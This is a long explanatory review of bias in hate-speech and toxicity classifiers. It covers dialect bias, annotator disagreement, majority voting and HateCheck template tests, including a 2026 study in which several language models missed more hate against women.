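Davidson and colleagues had no reason to expect the racial difference in the two rows for sexism. Feminist and anti-racist activists had labelled the Waseem data, so expert labelling did not obviously prevent the problem. Anyone who used such a classifier to compare sexism in two communities might largely be measuring differences in their dialects.

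Nobody had labelled the new tweets, so these ratios are not error rates, and some of the difference could be real. It could also reflect a few common words. A reclaimed form of the n-word was fifteen times as frequent in the black-aligned tweets. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on tweets that shared a keyword. Most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed, but many persisted. Among tweets containing "bitch", the Founta classifier classified 7.4% of the black-aligned ones as hate speech, against 2.7% of the white-aligned ones. The Waseem and Hovy classifier classified about 95% of both groups as sexist, so the word alone was nearly enough for that model to label a tweet sexist.

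The 2016 model identifies AAE partly by its vocabulary. If that vocabulary includes swear words and reclaimed slurs, the model will pick out tweets that a toxicity classifier is likely to flag anyway, so some of the measured gap between dialects may come from the dialect model. Sap and colleagues partly address this by also running their classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by survey participants who had stated their own race. The Davidson classifier rated tweets by African Americans as offensive about 1.5 times as often as tweets by white participants. This is less than the twofold gap they found with inferred dialect, as one would expect if many Black users seldom tweet in AAE, but it makes it unlikely that the dialect model produced the whole effect. However, these tweets had no human labels either, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the average tweet is no more toxic in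 one dialect than in another.

### Why abuse without slurs gets through

Abusive tweets are rare, at most about 3% of the total by one estimate, so annotators given a random sample would read mostly harmless text. Many researchers search for slurs instead, which finds abuse with less annotation effort but misses most abuse that contains no slur.

In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) used a list of 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words to measure the effect on three datasets. The table counts tweets labelled as hate speech in the Davidson and Founta datasets, and tweets labelled as abuse, a broader category, in AbuseEval.

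| Dataset | How its makers found tweets | Abusive tweets | Without any listed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Searching for slurs, then reading those users' other tweets | 1,430 | 22 (1.5%) |
| Founta | Random sample, plus negative tweets with slurs or swear words | 4,965 | 2,292 (46%) |
| AbuseEval | Searching for milder phrases such as "she is" and "gun control" | 2,927 | 2,163 (74%) |

The Davidson data contains 22 examples of hate without slurs for a model to learn from. The Founta data contains many more, but they are scattered among 68,051 tweets without a listed word, 92% of which are normal. A model that labels every such tweet harmless will usually be right, so training rewards it for doing so, just as training rewarded the invented model for treating "gay" as a sign of toxicity.

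Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT, a widely used language model, on each of the three datasets separately. Each time, it tended to classify tweets without listed words as harmless, whatever their true label. It caught a much larger share of the abuse without listed words in AbuseEval, which suggests that better sampling helps. But better sampling evidently doesn't solve the problem, since most of the abuse in AbuseEval had no listed word and BERT still tended to classify such tweets as harmless.

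Keyword searches don't explain the whole problem either. Wiegand and colleagues found that at least 77% of the abusive comments in a Jigsaw collection from Wikipedia contained an openly abusive word, although its makers had started from a random sample and added comments by blocked users. Perhaps most abuse on Wikipedia is crude, or perhaps annotators notice crude abuse more easily. In the Waseem and Hovy tweets, which came from a search for contentious topics, the share was 44%. A search by topic can therefore bring in more indirect sexism, but it can also teach the model to treat mentions of football as a sign of sexism.

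Yin and Zubiaga note that annotators of the Davidson data tended to label racism and homophobia as hate speech but sexism as only offensive. A model trained to predict the "hate" label would then learn to leave much sexism unflagged, even when it contains slurs.

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue that false alarms and missed abuse have a single cause: classifiers judge vocabulary instead of what a message does. Two of the three work for the company Tuteliq. The team tested five open systems in eleven languages on pairs of hateful and harmless sentences with similar wording. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system separated the sentences less well than native speakers did. This fits the counts above, though testing outputs can't establish that training data was the cause. Whatever the cause, they seem right to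 warn that a site that raises its threshold to stop flagging a dialect also removes some protection from its speakers.

### From a dataset to a deployed model

Counting words in a training set can reveal a correlation that a model could learn, but not whether a particular deployed model learned it. The ConceptNet post reported that Perspective scored "Hello, my name is Emily" at 0.04 and the same sentence with "Shaniqua" at 0.21. Its author attributed the difference to associations that the system had absorbed from text. Perspective's team replied that names such as "DeShawn" scored higher because of how the model handled words outside its vocabulary, and that the vocabulary happened to include the typical white American names. If so, the name "DeShawn" raised the score regardless of how many toxic comments mentioned it.

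Sap and colleagues found that Perspective's toxicity scores correlated with inferred AAE at 0.31 in the Davidson data and 0.45 in the Founta data, but at only 0.06 in a random sample of 100,000 tweets. The labelled datasets contain far more slurs and swearing than ordinary conversation, so they probably exaggerate how strongly the scores follow dialect in everyday use. But a weak average correlation can hide severe errors on particular expressions, like the one about seeing someone yesterday.

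Hartmann and colleagues point out that, without fuller records from Jigsaw, outsiders cannot tell whether Perspective's skew comes from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments. Dixon and colleagues could separate one cause from the others only because they controlled the training data and could retrain the model.

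## Surveys and experiments with annotators

A toxicity label records what a few people thought of a text, and other people might have labelled it differently. To find out how much this matters, researchers have compared the labels of men and women, asked annotators about their beliefs, and hired annotators from the groups that the texts mention.

Many of these studies measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

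α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the rate at which pairs of annotators disagree, and Dₑ is the rate at which they would disagree if the labels were all shuffled at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If half of all labels are "toxic", shuffled labels would disagree half the time, so annotators who disagree about a quarter of the texts have an alpha of 0.5.

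Alpha can be low even when people mostly agree, if one label is very common. For *Social or Individual Disagreement?* (2023), Chulvi, Fontanella and colleagues asked 76 psychology students to label 210 jokes in Spanish, all chosen because they conveyed prejudice against women. The students called the jokes sexist 81% of the time. If those labels were shuffled at random, two students would disagree only 31% of the time, so students who agreed on 70% of the jokes would have an alpha of 0.03. Chulvi and colleagues used another measure for this reason.

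### Women, men and people who have been harassed

Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, used 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. Ten crowd workers had rated each comment, and many had stated their gender. Women agreed with each other less than men did (alpha 0.468 against 0.494), and their toxicity ratings averaged 0.043 lower.

The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the labels of each sex and tested them on comments that the classifiers had not seen.

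| | Caught, of comments women found toxic | Caught, of comments men found toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on men's labels | 42% | 46% |
| Trained on women's labels | 43% | 47% |

Both kinds of classifier matched women's judgments less well than men's. Binns and colleagues describe this as more false positives for women, but their figures show more false negatives. The classifiers missed more of the comments that women found toxic, and did about equally well for men and women on harmless comments.

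Training on women's labels barely helped, so the gap probably wasn't due to men's opinions dominating the training data. Noise in the women's labels seems a more likely cause. Comments had fewer female raters than male ones, and the researchers built each label by randomly drawing ten ratings, with repeats, from the raters of one sex. Ten draws from three women give a less stable average than ten draws from six men, and unstable labels are harder to predict.

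In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger survey, in which 17,280 people in the United States rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment. At least one rater differed from the others on 85% of the comments, though the researchers had oversampled comments that people were likely to dispute. They also estimated how each rater trait changed the odds of calling a comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant.

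| Group | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important to them | Religion is not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ people | Everyone else | 1.64 |
| Past targets of toxic content | People never targeted | 1.48 |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 |
| Women | Men | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Have seen others targeted | Have not | 0.78 |

An odds ratio of 1.64 would turn a 30% chance of flagging a comment into about 41%.

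Binns and colleagues found that women gave lower ratings, and Kumar and colleagues found that groups at risk of harassment flagged more. These findings do not conflict, because the at-risk groups in the survey were LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had been harassed. Women as a whole did not flag more than men, and the small difference went the same way as on Wikipedia. Kumar and colleagues also controlled for past harassment, so if harassment makes women quicker to flag abuse, that effect appears in the row for past targets, not the row for women. Neither team separately analyzed comments about women, where a gender gap seems most likely.

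One 4chan comment in the survey said that "Women can't be responsible for hiring people" because they are hormonal. Kumar and colleagues give it as an example of comments with a median rating of "slightly toxic" or "moderately toxic". They count a comment as toxic only if it is rated "moderately toxic" or higher, so a sexist remark like this can be labelled non-toxic even if most raters found it at least slightly toxic.

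Kumar and colleagues also compared the ratings with Perspective's scores and found a correlation of only 0.39. Of the 100 comments that people rated furthest above Perspective's score, 39% were attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people. Of the 100 that Perspective scored furthest above people's ratings, 82% contained swearing that the raters did not mind.

Accuracy at predicting which comments a person wanted hidden rose from 37% with a single threshold for everyone to 68% with a separate threshold for each person. But the single threshold flagged most comments, and by the study's own figures, a filter that hid nothing would have been right more than half the time. The result for gender is more informative. Separate thresholds for men and women raised accuracy only to 40%, so knowing someone's gender evidently does little to help predict what that person wants filtered.

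### What annotators believe

Beliefs seem to matter more than gender, at least for judgments of racism. In Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues' *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts. Five were anti-Black but contained no swearing, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Five were harmless posts in African American English, and five were harmless posts with swear words. Participants also answered questions about their attitudes, including a standard scale of resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality.

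People who scored higher on that scale rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). The scale accounts for about a third of the variation between annotators in the racism ratings. Women rated these posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist than men did, but this difference was much smaller than the one associated with the scale.

For posts in African American English, the pattern reversed, and people with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call the posts racist (correlation 0.09). Black and white annotators did not differ significantly on these posts, although the researchers had expected them to. A second experiment, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, found effects in the same direction for both kinds of post.

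Sap and colleagues then compared Perspective's scores with annotators' ratings of how racist the posts were. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of those low in them. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers call the comparison a pilot, so the result is only a hint that Perspective's scores reflect some annotators' prejudices.

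Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, tested something similar for sexism. They took 1,600 texts from two existing datasets and had 43 crowd workers in the United Kingdom label them again, with up to 23 labels per text. The workers also completed three questionnaires:

- Right-wing authoritarianism is attachment to tradition and cultural conservatism.
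- Social dominance orientation is approval of hierarchies in which some groups rank above others.
- Hostile neosexism includes the belief that feminism has put men at an unfair disadvantage.

The table compares people who scored high on each scale with people who scored in the middle. The last column gives the estimate as an odds ratio.

| High score on | Estimate (log-odds) | Odds of labelling a text sexist |
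|---|---|---|
| Right-wing authoritarianism | +2.61 | 13.6 times as high |
| Social dominance orientation | −1.71 | 0.18 times as high |
| Hostile neosexism | −1.54 | 0.21 times as high |

The results for social dominance and neosexism are plausible because they resemble Sap and colleagues' finding on racism, that people who share a prejudice are less likely to object to it. The result for authoritarianism is harder to explain. Jiang and colleagues suggest a link to benevolent sexism, which tends to go with authoritarian attitudes, but it isn't clear why benevolent sexism would make someone label more texts sexist. Another possibility is that these annotators objected to crude language. In the American study, people with traditional values rated harmless swearing as more offensive. If the same thing happened here, annotators labeled some texts sexist because the language was rude.

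All three effects need confirmation. The authoritarianism scale had five levels, so some may have contained only a few of the 43 people. Those who scored "very high" did not differ significantly from the middle group. Men were more likely than women to label texts sexist, but this difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

Agreement between workers was also very low, with an alpha of 0.02. Some workers may have answered carelessly, though they could also have had very different ideas of sexism. Under the new majority labels, 503 texts counted as sexist or misogynistic, compared with 346 under the original labels. A classifier's measured error rate on these texts would therefore depend heavily on which set of labels was used.

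### Annotators from the groups concerned

If labels depend on who gives them, one remedy is to ask the people a text is about. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, had three groups of American raters label the same 25,500 news comments: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control group that was neither. Five people from each group rated each comment, for a total of 382,500 annotations.

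The differences between the groups were small. The control group's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ raters, and did not differ significantly from those of the African American raters. The gap was larger for threats, where the control group's odds were 0.82 and 0.71 times those of the two other groups. But the control raters were slightly more likely than the African American raters to call a comment an insult.

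On about 12% of comments, the average rating of a specialised group differed from the control group's by at least one point on a four-point scale. With only five raters in each group, some of these differences would arise by chance, and the study had no second control group to show how many. Goyal and colleagues stress that 71% of these comments mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those where the groups' averages matched. However, the researchers had chosen two thirds of all the comments for mentioning one of the two communities, so 71% is only slightly higher than expected.

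The recruitment may also have hidden real differences between groups. Candidates had to pass a test with answers fixed in advance, and the recruiting company kept the highest scorers. This made people with unusual views of toxicity less likely to be selected, whichever group they belonged to.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied reclaimed slurs, where membership of the group ought to matter most. They chose 100 texts for each of three slurs: the f-word for gay men, the n-word for Black people and the b-word for women. Annotators from the communities concerned said whether the slur in each text was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory, whom it targeted and in what context it appeared. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the text as hate speech, first if its author belonged to the group and then if the author did not.

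The last two columns give the average distance between Perspective's score for identity attacks and the share of annotators who would report the text.

| | Alpha, all questions | Alpha, "Is it derogatory?" | Distance from Perspective, author in the group | Distance from Perspective, author outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| n-word | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
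| b-word | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Annotators from the same community labeled what kind of slur reclamation they saw in each text, if any. They were unanimous on only 3–7% of texts, and in almost all of those they agreed that the slur was not reclaimed.

Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest some reasons. A trans interviewee did not use the f-word in a reclaimed way and thought of it as belonging to gay men who are not trans. Both people interviewed about the b-word first knew it as an insult to women and learned the friendly use later. Missing context also caused trouble, since some texts used the b-word for a dog and some used the f-word for cigarettes.

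Perspective's scores for texts containing the n-word were close to the annotators' views when they imagined an outsider as the writer (a distance of 0.14), but far from them when they imagined a Black writer (0.42). Every text with the word scored at least 0.40. The exact distances are uncertain because Chance and colleagues treat the score as a calibrated probability, which it isn't, and because each share of annotators is based on about six people, so one person's answer changes it considerably. But the same people judged the same texts in both cases, so these problems are unlikely to explain the difference between the two distances.

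Perspective performed best on the b-word but still made errors in both directions. It gave a high toxicity score to a woman's proud description of herself as a big Black "bitch", and a low score to a tweet that used the word to tell someone they had never played sports. Most annotators would have reported that tweet if its author were an outsider.

Only 21 people completed the task, and the paper gives two different counts of how many labelled the f-word and the b-word. The researchers recruited them through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, which are networks for people who work in AI, and do not claim that the results apply more widely. The sample is too specialised to show how common any opinion is among women or Black people, but it is enough to show that an annotator's group does not determine how that person will label a slur.

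### What a majority vote removes

Most datasets reduce several opinions to one label by majority vote. Suppose five annotators judge whether four invented comments are sexist, and only Dina and Eve recognise polite sexism.

| Comment | Ann | Bob | Carl | Dina | Eve | Majority label | Share saying "sexist" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Shut up and get back in the kitchen." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sexist | 100% |
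| "Let the men worry about the budget, dear." | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not sexist | 40% |
| "She argues very logically for a woman." | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not sexist | 40% |
| "The budget meeting is at noon." | No | No | No | No | No | Not sexist | 0% |

Dina and Eve always agree with each other, but the final labels don't record their view. The remark about the budget gets the same label as the notice about the meeting, so a classifier trained on these labels would learn that both are harmless. Dina and Eve would also look like poor annotators because they match the majority only half the time, and a quality check might remove them.

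When a majority vote decides the label, hiring more annotators makes the label more reliable but less likely to reflect a minority view. If 40% of the population finds a comment sexist, a random panel of five will label it sexist 32% of the time. A panel of 25 will do so 15% of the time, and a panel of 101 only about 2% of the time.

Some makers of sexism datasets keep each annotator's labels. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes how this was done for EXIST, a competition in detecting sexism in English and Spanish tweets. In 2023, the organisers had six people of varied age and gender label every tweet. They released all the labels and scored entries against both the majority label and the spread of labels.

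Annotators can differ widely in how often they label tweets sexist. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that, in the 2024 data, one of the 348 English annotators labelled 10.5% of the tweets sexist and another labelled 93%. Different panels read different tweets, which may explain part of that gap. But some annotators agreed with their own panel's majority less than half the time, even though their votes counted towards it.

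*Online Anti-sexist Speech* presents a 2025 dataset of tweets about British politics. Three annotators labelled each of 510 tweets, and the minority vote decided the final label, so a tweet counted as sexist if one annotator saw sexism and two did not. This preserves minority views such as Dina and Eve's, but it also lets one annotator's careless mistake decide the label.

The main argument for keeping annotators' disagreements is that they carry information. A site may want to treat a comment that 40% of readers find sexist differently from one that nobody finds sexist. Sap and colleagues also want dataset makers to report annotators' attitudes, so that users can see whose opinions the labels reflect. Chance and colleagues argue that disagreement within a community comes from people's histories and isn't annotator error.

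Keeping every annotator's view calls for caution, though, because some disagreement is error, and an alpha of 0.02 or 0.06 does not show how much. Having the same people label the same texts again would help separate error from real disagreement, since people should repeat a considered judgment more often than a mistake. Keeping every view also means keeping those of annotators who score high on hostile neosexism and rarely see sexism. Sites must still publish or withhold each comment, so someone has to decide whether 40% is enough.

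On balance, releasing the individual labels seems clearly better, because people can still compute a majority label from them but can't recover Dina and Eve's answers from the majority label alone. This doesn't settle whose answers should count when the site acts. For example, if a dataset maker has defined sexism precisely, some of the dissenting labels will be mistakes under that definition.

### Language models in place of annotators

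Recruiting enough women to label every text is expensive, so researchers have asked whether a language model could estimate how women would label it. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, used 120 online comments, each rated by at least 50 members of every group studied. They asked models what percentage of women would find each comment toxic and compared the answers with the average of the women's actual ratings. A single estimate from a good model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels.

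That is a useful result, but a lower bar than it may sound. If a share p of women find a comment toxic, the expected squared error from averaging k women's yes-or-no answers is:

p(1 − p)/k

If 40% of women object to a text and five women are asked, the expected squared error in estimating that share is 0.048, which is a typical error of about 22 percentage points. A model with the same error estimates the share as well as five women do. Many datasets have only three to five labels per text, so such a model can be about as accurate as the labels researchers usually have.

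People were worse than the models at guessing the group's average. They tended to underestimate how many would object, even when guessing for their own gender. But they were better than most models at telling which comments non-binary people and men would judge differently. In a separate dataset of conversations with chatbots, the tested model's error grew as the group became narrower. Longer reasoning sometimes made the models' estimates worse, apparently because they began applying a definition of toxicity instead of predicting opinion.

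Amin and colleagues tested predictions of averages, which are easier to predict than individual judgments. A model may correctly estimate that 40% of women object to a comment without being able to identify which women do. Jiang and colleagues used open models available in 2024 to predict individual annotators' judgments of sexism. Adding a short description of the annotator's background and attitudes raised Mistral's best result but lowered Llama 3's.

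The evidence on women's ratings therefore concerns toxicity, not sexism. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) tests a model on sexism directly, but doesn't ask it to predict women's opinions. Two people labelled parliamentary speeches, and their agreement was low. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two annotators and is 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, was 0.30 for hostile sexism and 0.27 for benevolent sexism. Anthropic's model Claude scored 0.54 and 0.46 against the final labels, which the annotators reached by resolving their disagreements. That process probably removed some careless mistakes, so Claude's higher scores do not mean that it judged sexism better than either annotator.

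## Tests that change only the group named in a sentence

A classifier that misses more abuse of women than of Muslims may be treating the two groups differently, or the abuse of women in the test set may be harder to recognise. Error rates on real texts can't show which explanation is right, because texts about different groups also differ in topic, style and vocabulary. Researchers therefore write a template such as "I hate [group]" and insert one group after another, keeping every other word the same. If the classification changes, the group name must have caused the change.

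Changing the group named in a sentence reveals bias only if every group should get the same score. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, put 125 groups, including Christians and white nationalists, into the same sentences. Mistral's moderation service scored praise of white nationalists above 0.99 for hate, while OpenAI's scored it 0.02. People could defend either score, and a higher score for praising white nationalists than for praising Christians would not show bias against white nationalists.

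### HateCheck

Dixon and colleagues had already used templates, but without having people check the labels. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) built a larger set, *HATECHECK*, which has become a standard test. They interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, asked what moderation systems get wrong, and combined the answers with earlier research into 29 functional tests. Eighteen of these cover ways of expressing hate, such as threats, slurs, rhetorical questions and deliberate misspellings. The other eleven cover harmless text that resembles hate, such as reclaimed slurs, counter-speech and negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die").

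Five annotators judged each sentence. The researchers dropped any sentence on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with every other sentence from the same template. This left 3,728 sentences, of which 2,563 are hateful.

They then tested four systems. Two were versions of BERT that they had trained on the Davidson and Founta tweets. The others were Perspective's identity attack score, with a threshold of 0.5, and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation service. The table shows accuracy on the 421 templates that exist for all seven groups.

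| Group named | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9% | 52.3% | 80.5% | 23.0% |
| Trans people | 69.1% | 69.4% | 80.8% | 26.4% |
| Gay people | 73.9% | 74.3% | 80.8% | 25.9% |
| Black people | 69.8% | 72.2% | 80.5% | 26.6% |
| Disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% | 79.8% | 23.0% |
| Muslims | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.6% | 27.6% |
| Immigrants | 70.5% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 25.9% |

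These figures combine missed hate with false alarms, since 325 of the templates are hateful and 96 are harmless. But the Davidson model must have missed a larger share of the hate against women than of the hate against any other group. It made 274 errors on sentences about women, so even if it wrongly flagged all 96 harmless ones, it missed at least 178 hateful ones, or 55%. For every other group, it missed at most 40%, even if all its errors were misses.

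The Davidson model was least accurate on women. A likely cause is that the Davidson annotators tended to label sexism as only offensive, and Röttger and colleagues counted offensive tweets as non-hateful when they trained the model. The Founta model was least accurate on disabled people.

Perspective's even results are less reassuring than they look, because a system that flagged every sentence would score 77% for every group, and Perspective flagged more than three quarters of all the cases in HateCheck. SiftNinja scored close to the 23% that a system would get by flagging nothing.

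A classifier can also be equally accurate for different groups but give them different scores. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, used 333 HateCheck templates and compared each group's score with the median score for the same template. Perspective, two academic classifiers and two sizes of Llama Guard 3 all tended to score a sentence lower if it named women or disabled people, and higher if it named gay people, Black people or Muslims. The largest shift, 34 points upwards for Black people, came from a classifier designed to reduce bias. The larger Llama Guard model showed less bias than the smaller one.

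A shift in score changes the verdict only if it moves the score across the threshold. To see how much this mattered, Jin and colleagues used a second collection of sentences, written by GPT-3.5. Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) had created it for *GPT-HateCheck* because they found HateCheck's sentences generic and too simple to resemble real posts. On these sentences, Perspective caught 62% of the hate against women and 97% of the hate against Black people. The wording differed between groups, so bias may not explain the whole gap. But when the researchers subtracted each group's average shift from its scores, Perspective caught 78% of the hate against women and 84% of that against Black people, which suggests that some of the gap came from the name of the group.

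### Four language models in 2026

In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four language models from Chinese developers on HateCheck. They asked each model to label every sentence as hateful or non-hateful and briefly explain why. All four scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on non-hateful ones.

Wang and Song then calculated what they call the within-template excess error for each group:

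Δ(g) = (1/N) × Σₜ [e(t, g) − ⅙ Σₕ e(t, h)]

N is the number of templates. e(t, g) is 1 if the model gets template t wrong when it names group g, and 0 if it gets it right. h runs over the six other groups. For hateful templates, an error is a miss. An invented test with four hateful templates shows how it works:

| Template | Sentence about women | Same sentence about the six other groups | Difference |
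|---|---|---|---|
| A | Missed | All caught | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| B | Missed | Three missed | 1 − 3/6 = 0.5 |
| C | Caught | One missed | 0 − 1/6 = −0.17 |
| D | Caught | All caught | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The average difference is 0.33, so the model's excess error for women is 33 percentage points. Subtracting the miss rate for the other groups (4 of 24, or 17%) from the rate for women (2 of 4, or 50%) gives the same answer. This difference is informative because the sentences are identical except for the group they name.

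The real results were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess misses for women, in points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) |

Hy4's gap amounts to about 27 extra misses over the 325 hateful templates, or only about 1% of all the hateful cases in HateCheck, so it barely affects overall accuracy. Someone choosing between these models by accuracy alone would not see the gaps. The model with the lowest balanced accuracy had almost no gap, and the one with the highest had the second-largest.

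Asking a human to check the models' less confident answers probably wouldn't help much either, because the models were about as confident in their mistakes about women as in their mistakes about other groups.

The confidence intervals are probably a little too narrow because the calculation treats the templates as independent. Some are misspelled copies of others, and Hy4 tended to miss both versions. Hy4's gap is probably too large for this to explain. DeepSeek's gap is less certain but probably still real.

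Wang and Song call the problem "structural", because the same weakness appeared in the BERT models years earlier. MiniMax's result counts against this, because that language model treats sentences about women almost exactly like the rest. The gap therefore probably depends on how developers train a model, and they may be able to remove it.

### Personal dislike or group hatred

The models' explanations suggest what went wrong. Hy4 labelled "I have so much disdain for these women" non-hateful, describing it as "strong personal dislike", but labelled the same sentence about trans people hateful because it expressed disdain for them "as a group".

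Wang and Song searched the reasons automatically for phrases of both kinds. When DeepSeek, GLM and Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women, 56–73% of their reasons contained phrases that described the hostility as personal or as not targeting a group. When the same models caught the same sentences about other groups, at most 7% of their reasons contained such phrases. In 22 of Hy4's 30 missed templates, the hostility was described as personal when the sentence was about women, and protected status was mentioned for at least one other group.

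The models' classifications of some sentences are partly defensible. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, while "that trans person" draws attention to a characteristic. A threat to murder "that trans person" therefore seems more likely to be about the group, even though only the name of the group has changed. A similar argument applies to "I really can't stand women like you", which Hy4 also passed. But it doesn't justify all the misses, since Hy4 passed "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women in general.

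The models were also inconsistent in labelling hostility to individuals. All four labelled "She should be killed" hateful, although HateCheck counts it as non-hateful because it names no protected group. But GLM labelled "I really am just going to murder that woman" non-hateful, and its explanation described the sentence as a hyperbolic expression of frustration with an individual.

One possible explanation is that the models didn't know that women count as a protected group. To test this, Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the instructions. The definition covers abuse of a protected group, or of its members "for being a part of that group", and lists sex among the protected characteristics.

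| Model | Excess misses for women without the definition | With the definition |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Hy4 Preview | 8.3 | 6.7 |

The definition did not close the gap. DeepSeek's gap fell by 1.8 points, with an interval from a fall of 4.1 to a rise of 0.5, so the definition may have helped considerably or not at all. Wang and Song's results therefore don't support their claim that it left the gap intact.

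The definition clearly did affect results for sentences about immigrants. It lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Its explanation was that immigrants were "not listed among the protected groups". So Hy4 used the definition, and its mistakes about women can't all be due to ignoring the instructions. The phrase "for being a part of that group" might have encouraged the personal reading, because a bare threat to a woman doesn't state a motive. But the same phrase applied to the other six groups, and DeepSeek caught the threat to murder "that [group member]" for all of them.

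The stated reasons may not be the real causes of the verdicts, because language models can give plausible explanations that do not match how they reached an answer. Wang and Song claim only to study the stated criteria. The instructions also listed the label before the reason, so a model may have chosen the label first and then justified it. The evidence for the gap comes from the labels and doesn't depend on the reasons, but a developer trying to fix the gap should be cautious about assuming that the personal reading caused it.

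### False alarms on harmless sentences

Wang and Song found much smaller differences between groups on harmless sentences. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless cases about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 mistakes on the cases about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, and HateCheck has no such sentences for some of the groups. On identical templates, GLM's excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points. None of the four models flagged harmless sentences about women significantly more often than the same sentences about other groups.

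With only 96 harmless templates, the test could easily miss a small bias. The interval for GLM's remaining gap runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points, so the gap may be trivial or fairly serious. An error that comes from the mix of test sentences can still do harm. If a site flags reclaimed slurs, the people who use them lose posts, however the classifier scores other sentences containing the word "Black".

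*Lost in Moderation* (2025) found nearly the opposite pattern in commercial moderation services. Changing the group affected the scores of harmless sentences more than those of hateful ones. Both findings can be true because this one is about scores and the other is about verdicts, and many harmless sentences score too low for a small rise to get them flagged.

The older systems did badly on reclaimed slurs. HateCheck has 81 such cases. In 2020, Perspective wrongly flagged all 19 that used the n-word and all 32 that used a form of the f-word, but it passed 12 of the 15 with "queer" and 11 of the 15 with the b-word. SiftNinja passed all 15 b-word cases and none of the others. These systems may have passed the b-word cases simply because they rarely treated the word as hateful, not because they recognized how women use it among themselves. If so, they would also tend to miss its hateful uses.

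Most of the classifiers also often mistook counter-speech for hate. HateCheck includes 173 harmless sentences that quote hate to condemn it, such as "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful". Perspective correctly classified only 16% of them as non-hateful in 2020, and the two BERT models did so for 27% and 33%. SiftNinja got 80% right, but it flagged few sentences of any kind.

Newer models seem much better at this. Wang and Song single out MiniMax for its errors on counter-speech, but it still passed 84% of the same sentences. It made these errors about equally often for every group. In at least one case, its output identified the derogatory phrase as a quotation but still flagged the sentence, evidently giving the quotation too little weight.

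Classifiers may also confuse hate with anger or sadness about hate. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the emotions in the sentences that GPT-3.5 had written, then measured accuracy on the harmless ones:

| Classifier | Harmless sentences with positive emotions | Harmless sentences with negative emotions |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 91% | 32% |
| Perspective | 95% | 83% |
| Llama Guard 3 (larger version) | 98% | 94% |

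HateBERT is a version of BERT trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities. On a site that used it, a woman's angry reply to sexist abuse would be far more likely to be flagged than a cheerful one. With Llama Guard, the difference would be small.

### Evidence from other models

The gap for women in Chinese models also appears in OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and Garland (2024) ran HateCheck on GPT-3.5 in autumn 2023 for *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate*. Hate against women must have made up 47.6% of the hateful cases the model missed. The paper calls this figure an error rate, but GPT-3.5 caught 98% of all hateful cases, and the percentages for the seven groups add up to about 100.

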